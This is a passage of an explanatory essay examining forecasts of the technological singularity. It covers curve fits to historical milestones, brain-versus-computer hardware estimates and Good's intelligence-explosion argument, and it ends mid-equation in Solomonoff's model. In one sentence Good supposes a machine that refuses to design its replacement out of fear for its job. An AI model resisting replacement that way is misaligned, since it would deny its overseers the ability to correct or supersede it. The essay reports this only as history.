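Modis fitted two curves to the milestones, one exponential and one logistic (S-shaped). On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is a little less than half as long as the one before. On the logistic curve, growth speeds up until a midpoint and then levels off at a ceiling, so the gaps shrink and then lengthen. The table shows what each curve implies, counting from 1995, the date Modis gave to the internet.

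| Milestone after the internet | Exponential curve | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2008 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2147 |
| Fourth | 2019 | 2271 |

The exponential series ends in 2020. In 2002 Modis counted from the time of writing instead and got 2026. People would by then have witnessed all the change that could ever happen, which he considered absurd. He preferred the S-curve, which also fitted somewhat better. Its midpoint fell around 1990, so on that curve the rate of change had already peaked.

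Modis's common-sense argument that gaps between events of that size can't shrink to days is sound, but it doesn't show when the shrinking will stop. The two curves are nearly identical until they approach the midpoint, so only the last few gaps can distinguish them. When Modis applied his method to Richard Coren's list of thirteen transitions, the midpoint was around 1860. Modis called the agreement with 1990 exceptionally good, though partly luck. The 130-year difference is small relative to the age of the universe, but very large for anyone who wants to know whether change will slow down in their lifetime.

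### Panov's and Korotayev's formulas

Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, worked from a list of his own. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, named nineteen "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. He fitted them with

tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ

where tₙ is the date of revolution number n, T is the whole span of time, α is the factor by which the gaps shrink, and t* is the date on which the revolutions converge. This is the halving example in general form. The fit gave α = 2.67, plus or minus 0.15, and t* = 2004, plus or minus 15 years.

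Panov was more interested in extending the series backwards, which implies that the chemistry leading up to life took five to seven billion years. The Earth isn't old enough for that, so he suggested that the process began on older planets and spread through the Galaxy. He called the formula a description of the facts and warned against using it for serious prediction of the far future.

Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow turned the lists into explicit hyperbolas. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, calculated the number of turning points per year, y, after each event. For the list that Kurzweil took from Modis, the best fit was

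y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

and for Panov's list it was

y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

Each curve accounted for more than 99.8 percent of the variation. The constant of about 2 means that each gap is roughly half of the time remaining, as in the invented example. Panov's list gives 2004 by Panov's method and 2027 by Korotayev's, a difference of 23 years due to the method alone.

Taken literally, the 2029 formula starts from the internet in 1995 and puts further turning points in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each comparable to the industrial revolution. The method has no rule for deciding what counts as a turning point, so one person could match the first two dates to neural networks that recognise images and to mRNA vaccines, while another could find no match for any of the four.

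Korotayev takes the date as a sign of an inflection point, after which global development slows down, rather than as a literal singularity. He argues that this slowdown began decades before that date, around 1973, much as population growth stopped following its own hyperbolic curve before 2026.

### McKenna's Timewave

Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs, gave a much more exact date based on much weaker evidence. He and his brother Dennis set out the idea in *The Invisible Landscape* (1975). Terence McKenna derived a jagged curve from the traditional order of the 64 hexagrams in the *I Ching*, a Chinese book of divination, and took it to show how "novelty" rises and falls throughout history. The curve ends at zero, when novelty becomes infinite. He settled on 21 December 2012 for this end point, which was also the end of a long cycle in the Maya calendar.

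Modis and Panov chose their events, but the years between those events are real quantities that another person can dispute. McKenna's novelty has no unit, and nobody measured it. The shape of the Timewave was fixed before he compared it with any history, so he could only slide it along the calendar until its dips seemed to match wars, inventions and revolutions. With so many dips and so many events, he was almost certain to find matches. McKenna died in 2000, and the day he had named passed without the transformation. His forecast is one of the clearest misses among the singularity dates because he gave a specific day and expected something nobody could have overlooked.

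### Choosing the events

There is no rule for what counts as a turning point. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) asked why Kurzweil's chart included stone tools, wheels and printing but left out aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and art. Panov conceded that there is "no exact method" for selecting revolutions and offered his list as a hypothesis.

The choice of events matters most near the end of a list. To calculate the pace after 1950, Korotayev used one more event from the Russian version of Panov's list, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. By itself, that 41-year gap implies a singularity in the mid-2020s. If Panov had instead chosen the first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, the gap would be 21 years and the same formula would give a date of about 1990.

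Memory also favours recent events. The five events in the invented list happened 1600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before 2000. Someone in 2000 who remembered one great event for every doubling of distance into the past would write that list and find a singularity in 2000, just as someone with the same habit in 1500 would have found one in 1500. If this bias is at work, the calculated dates should fall close to the years in which people made the calculations, and mostly they do. Panov's date of 2004 came from work he first presented in 2003. In 2001, Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian author whom Korotayev discusses, calculated a date of 1981.

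The straight line on Kurzweil's chart is weaker evidence than it appears for a related reason. On any list that continues to the present, the gap after each event must be shorter than the event's age. An event a thousand years ago, for example, must be followed by another less than a thousand years later. On Modis's list, the gap is about half of the event's age after the Cambrian explosion, about two fifths after the domestication of fire, and nearly three fifths after the Renaissance. When ages run from billions of years down to decades, points that stay within such limits will look like a straight line on doubly logarithmic axes, and a compiler can produce them just by picking a few events from each era. Such a list should also give an exponent close to 1, the result that impressed Korotayev more than the agreement on dates.

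The method of compiling can also hide acceleration. Carl Sagan squeezed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second stands for nearly 500 years. His last eleven entries, from the early Egyptian dynasties to the present, are 400 to 500 years apart, so his list shows a steady pace of history for almost five thousand years. Modis recognised this as an effect of the calendar. He sorted his own dates into time intervals that widened logarithmically into the past, each chosen to hold one cluster of events. This procedure partly evens out the spacing of the milestones on a logarithmic scale before anyone fits a curve.

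Even so, human life has changed more in the past ten thousand years than in the ten thousand before, and the population record shows a speed-up without anyone having to choose milestones. But only the last few events on a list help to distinguish a singularity in 2029 from one in 2060. Moving the singularity to the later date lengthens the interval from the domestication of fire by about 0.01 percent and the interval from 1950 by nearly 40 percent.

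### Do independent lists agree?

The defenders' best reply is that people who knew nothing of one another's work reached the same result. Nazaretyan wrote in *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle* that independent Australian, Russian and American calculations placed a crucial turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev disputed this version of the claim. The Australian, Graeme Snooks, had calculated no singularity date, Kurzweil had not extrapolated his chart mathematically, and Panov had arrived at 2004.

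Korotayev's own version is more careful. He had many objections to the events and dates that Modis and Panov chose, and says he began to take their lists seriously only when nearly the same equation fitted both. The two men had not known of each other, and Korotayev found no source in common when he compared their bibliographies. Modis used works published in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian works or Russian translations. Modis's list has 27 milestones after Kurzweil removed the Big Bang, and Panov's has about 20. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both.

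This establishes that neither man copied the other, but not that their lists are independent in the way the argument requires. For the human part of his list, Panov followed the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergey Kapitza. Diakonov had already written that history was accelerating towards a singularity in the near future, and Kapitza had already proposed that its phases shrink by a factor of 2.5 to 3, a range that includes Panov's 2.67. Panov therefore found acceleration in periods he had taken from people who divided history with acceleration in mind.

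Nor can Kurzweil's fifteen lists count as fifteen witnesses. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, complained that he had supplied the data himself and had warned that two of the lists were not independent. One was his own. The other came from the biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, who sent events without dates, and Modis filled the dates in. The fifteenth list was simply an average of thirteen of the others. (Boyer had also included two future milestones, in which humans devastate the environment and then disappear. Modis left them out of the analysis.)

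The weakness is worst for recent milestones, which do the most to determine whether the forecast date is 2029 or some other year. Among the twelve lists that Modis collected from other people, only Sagan's dealt with the twentieth century, and the calendar had distorted it. Modis added his own list partly to fill that gap, so the recent milestones came largely from him.

Korotayev also argues that both dates nearly match 2026, the date given by the population formula. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that population grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 between successive turning points in human history. Under hyperbolic growth, the gaps between turning points then shrink by the same factor. This is an attractive explanation for the human part of the lists, but it would mean that they reflect the same population curve, which has already failed. It also doesn't explain why the series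 should extend back to the first cells. Korotayev warns in a note that the match between the dates involves a large element of coincidence.

### What the authors did next

Panov's margin of error ended in 2019. He had written only that humanity was living near the end of a four-billion-year cycle, and had not named an event that would mark that end, so he had nothing to retract when the date passed. According to Korotayev, Panov went on to study the slowing of scientific and technological growth. His later articles on the Sociostudies site include "Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations".

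Slides by Korotayev (2022) repeat the 2027 formula and the prediction of a slowdown, and in 2025 he reissued the analysis of Modis's list with 2029 unchanged. Both years are still ahead. He thinks a long-term slowdown is already under way, so a sustained and rapid acceleration in the late 2020s would be evidence against his view, even though it would come close to the date in his formula.

Modis (2022) declared the conclusions of twenty years earlier still valid and expected the next milestones around 2033 and 2078. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis had seen none of them. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, then counted AI as the latest milestone, comparable to the internet, and Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dated it to 2023. By his own reckoning, the milestone after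 the internet therefore came fifteen years after the exponential curve's date of 2008 and ten years before the S-curve's date of 2033.

He responded with a new list of fourteen milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire, and a new bell-shaped curve for the rate of change. On this curve, the next milestone falls around 2050 and is probably a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. The peak rate of change, which was around 1990 on the old curve, now falls between the internet and AI, much nearer to AI. The internet came 46 years after the milestone before it, and AI came 28 years after the internet, so his list does not yet show the slowdown he announced in 2002.

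## Dates from comparing computers with the brain

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, then a student working on robot vision at Stanford University, realised that the laboratory's computer was far too slow to do the work of a pair of eyes. He tried to estimate how much faster it would have to be to do the work of a whole brain. Many later forecasters used the same comparison to date human-level AI, and from that the singularity. Engineers already measure the power of computers, so forecasters don't have to judge which historical events count. Estimates of the brain's power are much less certain, and a computer as powerful as a brain would still need software to match human intelligence.

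### From a retina to a date

To calculate a date, a forecaster estimates the brain's computing power, extends the trend in computing power per dollar, and finds the year when the trend reaches that level. Most forecasters then add some years for developing the software.

For the first step, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used the retina, because it is one of the few pieces of nervous tissue whose job he could also program. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting edges or movement in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each report. The retina is therefore worth

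1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10¹⁴.

That last multiplication is the weakest step because it assumes that brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Scaling by the number of neurons instead (100 million in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) gives 10¹², a hundred times less. Moravec preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger. He checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so a brain estimate ten times higher or lower would also have passed the check.

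The second step relies on Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) complained that the law's meaning was unclear and proposed restating it in terms of computing power per dollar. Moravec found that this had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

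The crossing date then follows from

year = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain's power / computer's power)

Moravec's magazine article *Rise of the Robots* uses a $1,600 Apple laptop from 1999 as its example of a current machine. The laptop carried out a little over 500 million instructions a second. Moravec estimates that the brain is 200,000 times as powerful, a difference of between 17 and 18 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that would take about 26 years, so a laptop at that price would match a brain in 2025. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's power and other doubling times.

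| Brain estimate, operations per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Moravec, 1988) | 2013 | 2020 | 2028 |
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2025 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, 2005) | 2023 | 2035 | 2048 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom's upper figure, 1997) | 2027 | 2040 | 2054 |
| 10¹⁹ (Kurzweil, every neuron in detail) | 2033 | 2050 | 2067 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only three to seven years, and a thousandfold error moves it by ten to twenty. Bostrom used this to argue that the exact estimate hardly matters. His argument holds for a tenfold error when computers improve quickly, but the estimates in the table differ by a factor of a million, and any error moves the date further when computing power doubles more slowly.

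No forecaster had a trend line for software to extrapolate. In 1978 Moravec allowed no delay for software, provided that programmers kept pace. In a 2015 forecast listed by AI Impacts, the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave an even chance that software would follow within ten years of sufficient hardware. These allowances for software are guesses, and they can move a date as much as a thousandfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power can.

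### Moravec's dates from 1978 to 1998

Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated in two ways that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. First, he estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-point image, while the PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation. This gives a ratio of 1.6 million, which he reduced to 100,000 because a program need not examine every part of every picture.

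His other method counted changes of state. Forty billion neurons, each switching on or off up to a thousand times a second, can produce 40 trillion bits a second. His figure for the PDP-10 was 8.5 million bits a second. The ratio is nearly five million, though he called it about a million.

The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected the new microprocessors to make it fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A million dollars bought a thousand small computers in 1978, so by his forecast it would buy the equivalent of a million in 1988, enough to match a brain.

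The hardware forecast was wrong regardless of progress in software. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, the computing power of a million-dollar machine of the 1970s still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. The price had fallen steeply, but by far less than a factor of a thousand. AI researchers did not benefit from the fall, because their budgets shrank as quickly as prices did. In the mid-1960s they used $10 million computers, and by the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations of roughly the same speed.

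In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec raised his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹³ operations a second. He projected that, if the trend in computing power continued, a $10 million supercomputer would match this before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. The 2010 date was for hardware that only a government or a large company could afford, though some later readers took it as his date for human-level AI. He expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years.

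By 1998 he had raised the estimate another tenfold, to 10¹⁴. The date for a $1,000 machine stayed in the 2020s or around 2030 because the price of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed. He expected the largest supercomputers to surpass the brain's computing power within about a decade, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. Human-like machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. His book *Robot*, published around the same time, put machines far beyond people at 2050 and human-level machines at about 2040, ten or twenty years after he expected the hardware to be affordable.

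### Waltz, Vinge and Bostrom

Several forecasts in other groups also rely on hardware, among them Good's 1993, Yudkowsky's 2021 and half of Eder's 2035. One of the more cautious hardware forecasts came from David Waltz in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of the journal Daedalus. Waltz worked for Thinking Machines Corporation, which made the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors. He used an estimate by the mathematician Jacob Schwartz that gave the machine one twenty-millionth of the brain's processing power. Five of the machines would cost $20 million and have one four-millionth of the brain's power. The American military research agency DARPA was aiming for a thousandfold improvement every ten years, and at that pace $20 million would buy a brain's processing power by 2012.

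Waltz calculated memory separately. He estimated the brain's capacity at 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes, which would have cost about $20 trillion in 1988. Memory had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, so the price would fall to $20 million in thirty years, and he expected the complete hardware by 2017. The software would not be ready until well after that. The machine might then need twenty years to learn what a person learns by adulthood, and researchers would probably have to run the experiment more than once. His reasoning therefore implies a date later than about 2037, which is often given as his forecast.

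By Moravec's 1978 figure for the brain, the Connection Machine was only about eleven times too slow, rather than twenty million times. The comparison is rough because the two men counted bits differently, but such a large difference shows how little anyone knew about the brain's computing power.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, based his thirty-year forecast on the observation that "progress in hardware has followed an amazingly steady curve in the last few decades". He gave no figure for the brain. He conceded that "AI enthusiasts have been making claims like this for thirty years", and so added the window of 2005 to 2030.

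A trend in computing power gives a date for the singularity only if someone specifies how much power is needed. Vinge came closest to doing so when he described a workshop that Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is nearly the same as Vinge's own window. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, and that computers might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. Vinge took that possibility seriously and wrote that, if it were true, hardware might level off early in the new century and the singularity might never come. He also expected the software to need many false starts, so that the first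 self-aware machines would run on hardware substantially more powerful than a brain.

Bostrom estimated that matching the brain would take between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower figure is Moravec's, and it assumes that a program can imitate a thousand neurons at a time without simulating each one. For the upper figure, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result. The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If their speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for machines that powerful.

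Bostrom expected researchers to develop the software by borrowing the brain's learning rules. He found it plausible that the brain uses only two or three of them. One part of the cortex can often take over the work of another, which suggested to him that genes determine little of the cortex's detailed structure. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain to make this possible by about 2012. He expected human-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman intelligence, because faster processors would make it think faster even without better software. He therefore made a case for superhuman AI arriving in the first third of the century, but later gave this less than even odds.

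### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from models of its parts. One model of human hearing needed about 10¹¹ calculations a second to locate sounds as well as a person does, and the regions involved hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which suggests 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, needed 10⁸ calculations a second, which suggests 10¹⁵. He used 10¹⁶ to be cautious. Copying a particular person's mind might take 10¹⁹, because the copy would have to include details of individual neurons.

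A personal computer in 2005 performed a little over 10⁹ calculations a second, and Kurzweil's chart showed $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ by 2025. That would take about 23 doublings in twenty years, or one every ten months, which is faster than any rate Moravec had recorded. Kurzweil then argued for an earlier date, about 2020, because specialised chips could improve performance per dollar by up to a thousandfold and people could also use idle computers on the internet. He expected the software to take about a decade longer, which gives his date of 2029 for human-level AI. By then, he expected, brain scans and models of brain regions would also have improved exponentially, enough for engineers to copy the brain's methods.

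He reached 2045 by adding up all the world's computing. Ten billion people with 10¹⁶ calculations a second each make 10²⁶ for the human race. By the mid-2040s he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ by itself, and the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion purchases of $1,000. The machines built in one year would then perform

10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

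or a billion times as much as all human brains together.

Kurzweil expected one machine to match one person in 2029, and a single year's new machines to be a billion times as powerful as all of humanity sixteen years later. A single artificial mind in 2029 would add little to a world with billions of human ones. He did not expect each year's new computing to match the human race until the early 2030s, and his threshold was another twenty to thirty doublings beyond that. In this calculation, nothing that happens in 2029 causes the event of 2045, because both dates are points on one curve that he expected to continue at its own pace whether or not machines were helping to design their successors.

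### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers kept closely to the schedule. The table counts the arithmetic operations that each machine's makers or testers reported, usually on 64-bit numbers for supercomputers and on 32-bit or shorter numbers for graphics cards.

| Forecast of hardware | Predicted date | Reached |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988: 10¹³ in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | By 2004 |
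| Bostrom: 10¹⁴ in the fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ in the fastest supercomputer | Early 2010s | 2011 |
| Bostrom: 10¹⁷ in the fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Moravec 1988: 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | About 2017 |
| Moravec 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | About 2020, in low-precision arithmetic |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 | Not yet |

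The $1,000 rows count only a graphics card, not the rest of the computer. Graphics cards were first made to draw video games, but they also suit neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose connections change as they learn. Kurzweil had counted on specialised chips of this kind, but his date was too early even with them. In 2020 a $700 card performed about 10¹⁴ low-precision operations a second, a hundredth of his figure. Even a $1,000 card of 2025 reached only about a fifth of it, by its maker's most favourable count.

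The hardware Waltz predicted was also late. In November 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Titan, cost nearly $100 million and reached only about a sixtieth of Schwartz's estimate, counting each operation as 64 bits. Memory chips holding 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2017. Disks with that capacity cost only one or two million dollars, and Waltz had noted in a footnote that disks would reach the target before memory chips did.

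Kurzweil's 2045 threshold for the singularity now looks harder to meet on time than his 2029 date for human-level AI. Chip companies sell on the order of ten million advanced AI processors a year, each performing roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they add perhaps 10²² to 10²³ operations a second of computing capacity each year. To reach his threshold of 10³⁵ by 2045, that annual addition would have to double every five or six months for more than eighteen years. Human-level AI could therefore arrive on his date and the singularity, as he defined it, decades later, unless AI greatly sped up chipmaking.

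Computers did not gain human-level abilities when they first reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's power, 10¹⁴ operations a second. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed that speed in 2005, and its owners used it to simulate nuclear weapons, much as Moravec had predicted for such expensive machines. One of the best achievements in AI that year was a driverless car that finished a 132-mile course through the desert. In 2011 IBM's Watson, which ran at close to Moravec's figure (about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second), beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* but could not hold a conversation.

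Programs that could talk about almost any subject, write working code and pass professional exams reached the public in 2022 and 2023. This was about seventeen years after the fastest supercomputer passed Moravec's figure, but only two or three years after a graphics card costing less than $1,000 did. The timing favours his argument that AI has to wait for cheap computing. It is weaker evidence for the comparison with the brain, because the programs did not run on one cheap card, and because the estimates covered so many decades that one was likely to fall near the event.

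The order in which machines gained abilities is also evidence against the comparison. Moravec rated computers by the animals whose nervous systems they matched, and put his company's self-navigating vehicles of 2004 at about the level of a guppy. In *Robot* he expected machines to reach the level of a lizard, then a mouse, then a monkey, and to gain human reasoning last. By 2026 AI systems were solving research problems in mathematics, while robots were still clumsier than most mammals.

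### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity would not come by 2045. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but said that running existing software faster would not make it intelligent. They argued that intelligent software depends on scientific discoveries that do not follow Moore's law.

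Allen and Greaves described three ways of getting the software, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They argued that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would need a massive acceleration of science, because researchers had barely begun. They expected progress to slow instead, because each discovery about the brain tends to reveal more complexity to explain, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They concluded that such a singularity would be "a very long time coming", according to an extract on the website *Existential risk from AI*.

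Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen had cited only a 2001 essay and seemed not to have read the book he was criticising. To show that software also improves, he cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. The example is good evidence that software can improve quickly, but mathematicians had already defined that problem precisely, which nobody had done for thinking.

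Kurzweil's stronger argument was that the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections separately. After compression, the human genome holds about 50 million bytes, and he attributed about half of that to the brain. The connections must therefore come from a fairly short set of instructions, repeated many times and then shaped by experience. In his book he had given the example of the cerebellum, where one basic wiring pattern recurs billions of times. This suggests that an intelligent system need not have a complicated design. It doesn't show that neuroscientists would succeed by 2029, because even a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand.

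In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the blogger Cannon (2011) made the simpler objection that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand, so engineers might build a mind without first explaining how one works. Cannon was thinking of brain scanning, which has not produced such a machine, but the general point proved right sooner than either side had reason to expect.

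### What large trained models changed

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each, to train a neural network to recognise objects in photographs. It beat the competing programs by a wide margin. The network had 650,000 artificial neurons and learned by backpropagation, a method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Bostrom had written in 1997 that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and "doesn't scale well". He had expected neuroscientists to discover the brain's own learning rules by 2012. They had not, and researchers went ahead with backpropagation.

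Over the following decade, companies found that networks of much the same design kept improving when trained with more data and computing power. This weakens Allen's distinction between hardware and software, because more computing power produced better software. The instructions for building and training a large language model are fairly short, which fits Kurzweil's argument about the genome, and most of the model's abilities come from adjusting billions of numbers during training. But researchers also had to invent new network designs and training methods, and Allen was right that nobody could predict those inventions from trends in hardware.

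He was right about the brain as well. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The Blue Brain project, which began in 2005 with the aim of simulating brains in detail, ended in 2024 without having simulated a human one. Kurzweil had expected brain research to provide the software for human-level AI by 2029, and that research was far behind his schedule. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, he will have been largely wrong about the method.

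Large models also changed which quantity a forecaster should estimate, from the operations per second needed to run a machine to the total number needed to train it. Earlier forecasters estimated how many operations a second a brain performs because they imagined a machine doing a person's thinking in real time. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needs only a few trillion operations a second to write at about the pace people read, well below Moravec's figure for the brain. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken a computer running at Moravec's figure about a hundred years.

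Moravec came closest to describing this in his 1998 paper, where he wrote that large computers at the factory might process big sets of examples and distil the results into settings for many smaller machines to copy. Waltz had made a similar point in Daedalus ten years earlier, writing that an intelligent system would have to learn much of its structure from experience, although engineers would also have to build in some structure from the start. But Moravec did not connect the idea with his reason for waiting until computers cost $1,000. A company that can copy a trained mind millions of times has good reason to use a $20 million machine, or a far more expensive one, to make the first copy. Once companies saw this, they could spend more instead of waiting for the price of computing to fall.

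Later forecasters built this into their calculations. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithms separately. AI Impacts lists her median date as 2050. A year later Daniel Kokotajlo argued for a date before 2040, reasoning that 10²⁹ operations, about 300,000 times what GPT-3 used, would probably be enough and that someone would probably have carried out a training run of that size by then. Cotra's calculation still uses the brain as a guide to how much training is enough, so the oldest uncertainty in the method remains.

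## Dates from machines that speed up their own improvement

Kurzweil reached his date of 2045 without accounting for the help that intelligent machines might give in designing their successors. Other forecasters based their dates on that help. If machines do the research that produces better machines, each improvement shortens the time to the next, and under some assumptions the total time is only a few years.

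### Good's argument and his dates

I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

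Someone must first build a machine that surpasses people, and Good thought this would take little more than building one that equals them. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since the usual way of making human brains is easier. Good replied that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. He had explained why in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), which pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that human forms appeared only in about the last million. He concluded that the hard part should be matching a small lizard, and that going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton should add only a small percentage to the cost. Like Moravec's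 later forecasts, this argument assumes that machines gain abilities in the order evolution did, which they have not.

The larger gap in Good's argument concerns the machines that follow the first. By his definition, an ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than any person, but that doesn't guarantee that the next machine will be much better or come sooner. Good considered a machine that refuses to design its replacement because it fears for its job, and answered that it could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment. But he gave no figure for the speed of improvement. In 1962 he had explained that by "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, which is still far from infinitely fast. An associate editor of the book added a note to the essay warning that some scientific problems might delay even a very capable machine for a very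 long time.

Good's earliest date was 1978, which he offered in 1962 "for what it is worth". He gave no calculation for the year, but he did estimate the machine's cost, based on the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex. He said this estimate might be too high because electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons.

By 1965 I. J. Good had retreated to saying that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, and he labelled this as opinion. His 1965 paper gives some evidence about timing. He thought large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by 1980, and that people working closely with computers would by then have achieved enough to attract large grants. The leading supercomputer of 1980 ran at about 80 million pulses a second, and ordinary computers did not reach a billion until 2000. He estimated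 that simulating a whole person would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million. The cost was several hundred times that funding, and he did not estimate how quickly falling prices would close the gap.

In 1970 Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine in 1993, plus or minus a decade. According to AI Impacts, he based the date on the number of neurons in the brain and on when engineers would have either cheap, fast and well-organised components or a good understanding of language. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he also sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. His range ended in 2003, and no such machine had been built. Between 1962 and 1970 his central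 date moved fifteen years later, so the machine was seven years further off than when he started.

His prediction of the method was much more accurate. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, learn through positive and negative reinforcement, and be highly skilled with language. This is a fair outline of the AI systems of the 2020s, and he wrote it when the best-known programs played draughts and proved elementary theorems.

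### Solomonoff's infinity point

Good did not specify how fast the improvements would follow one another. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave equations for their pace. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, called these equations arguably the first formal mathematical model of the singularity.

Solomonoff began with a series of milestones. He allowed 1 to 50 years for the general theory of problem solving, but thought 2 to 25 years much more likely. The table uses that narrower range and adds the intervals he gave for the later milestones.

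| Milestone | Interval | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| General theory of problem solving | 2 to 25 years from 1985 | 1987 to 2010 |
| A machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and one that can read almost any English text | 5 to 10 years later | 1992 to 2020 |
| Near-human problem solving in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years later | About 1997 to 2025 |
| Capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years later | 2007 to 2035 |
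| Many times that capacity | About 11 years later | 2018 to 2046 |

The last interval comes from two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

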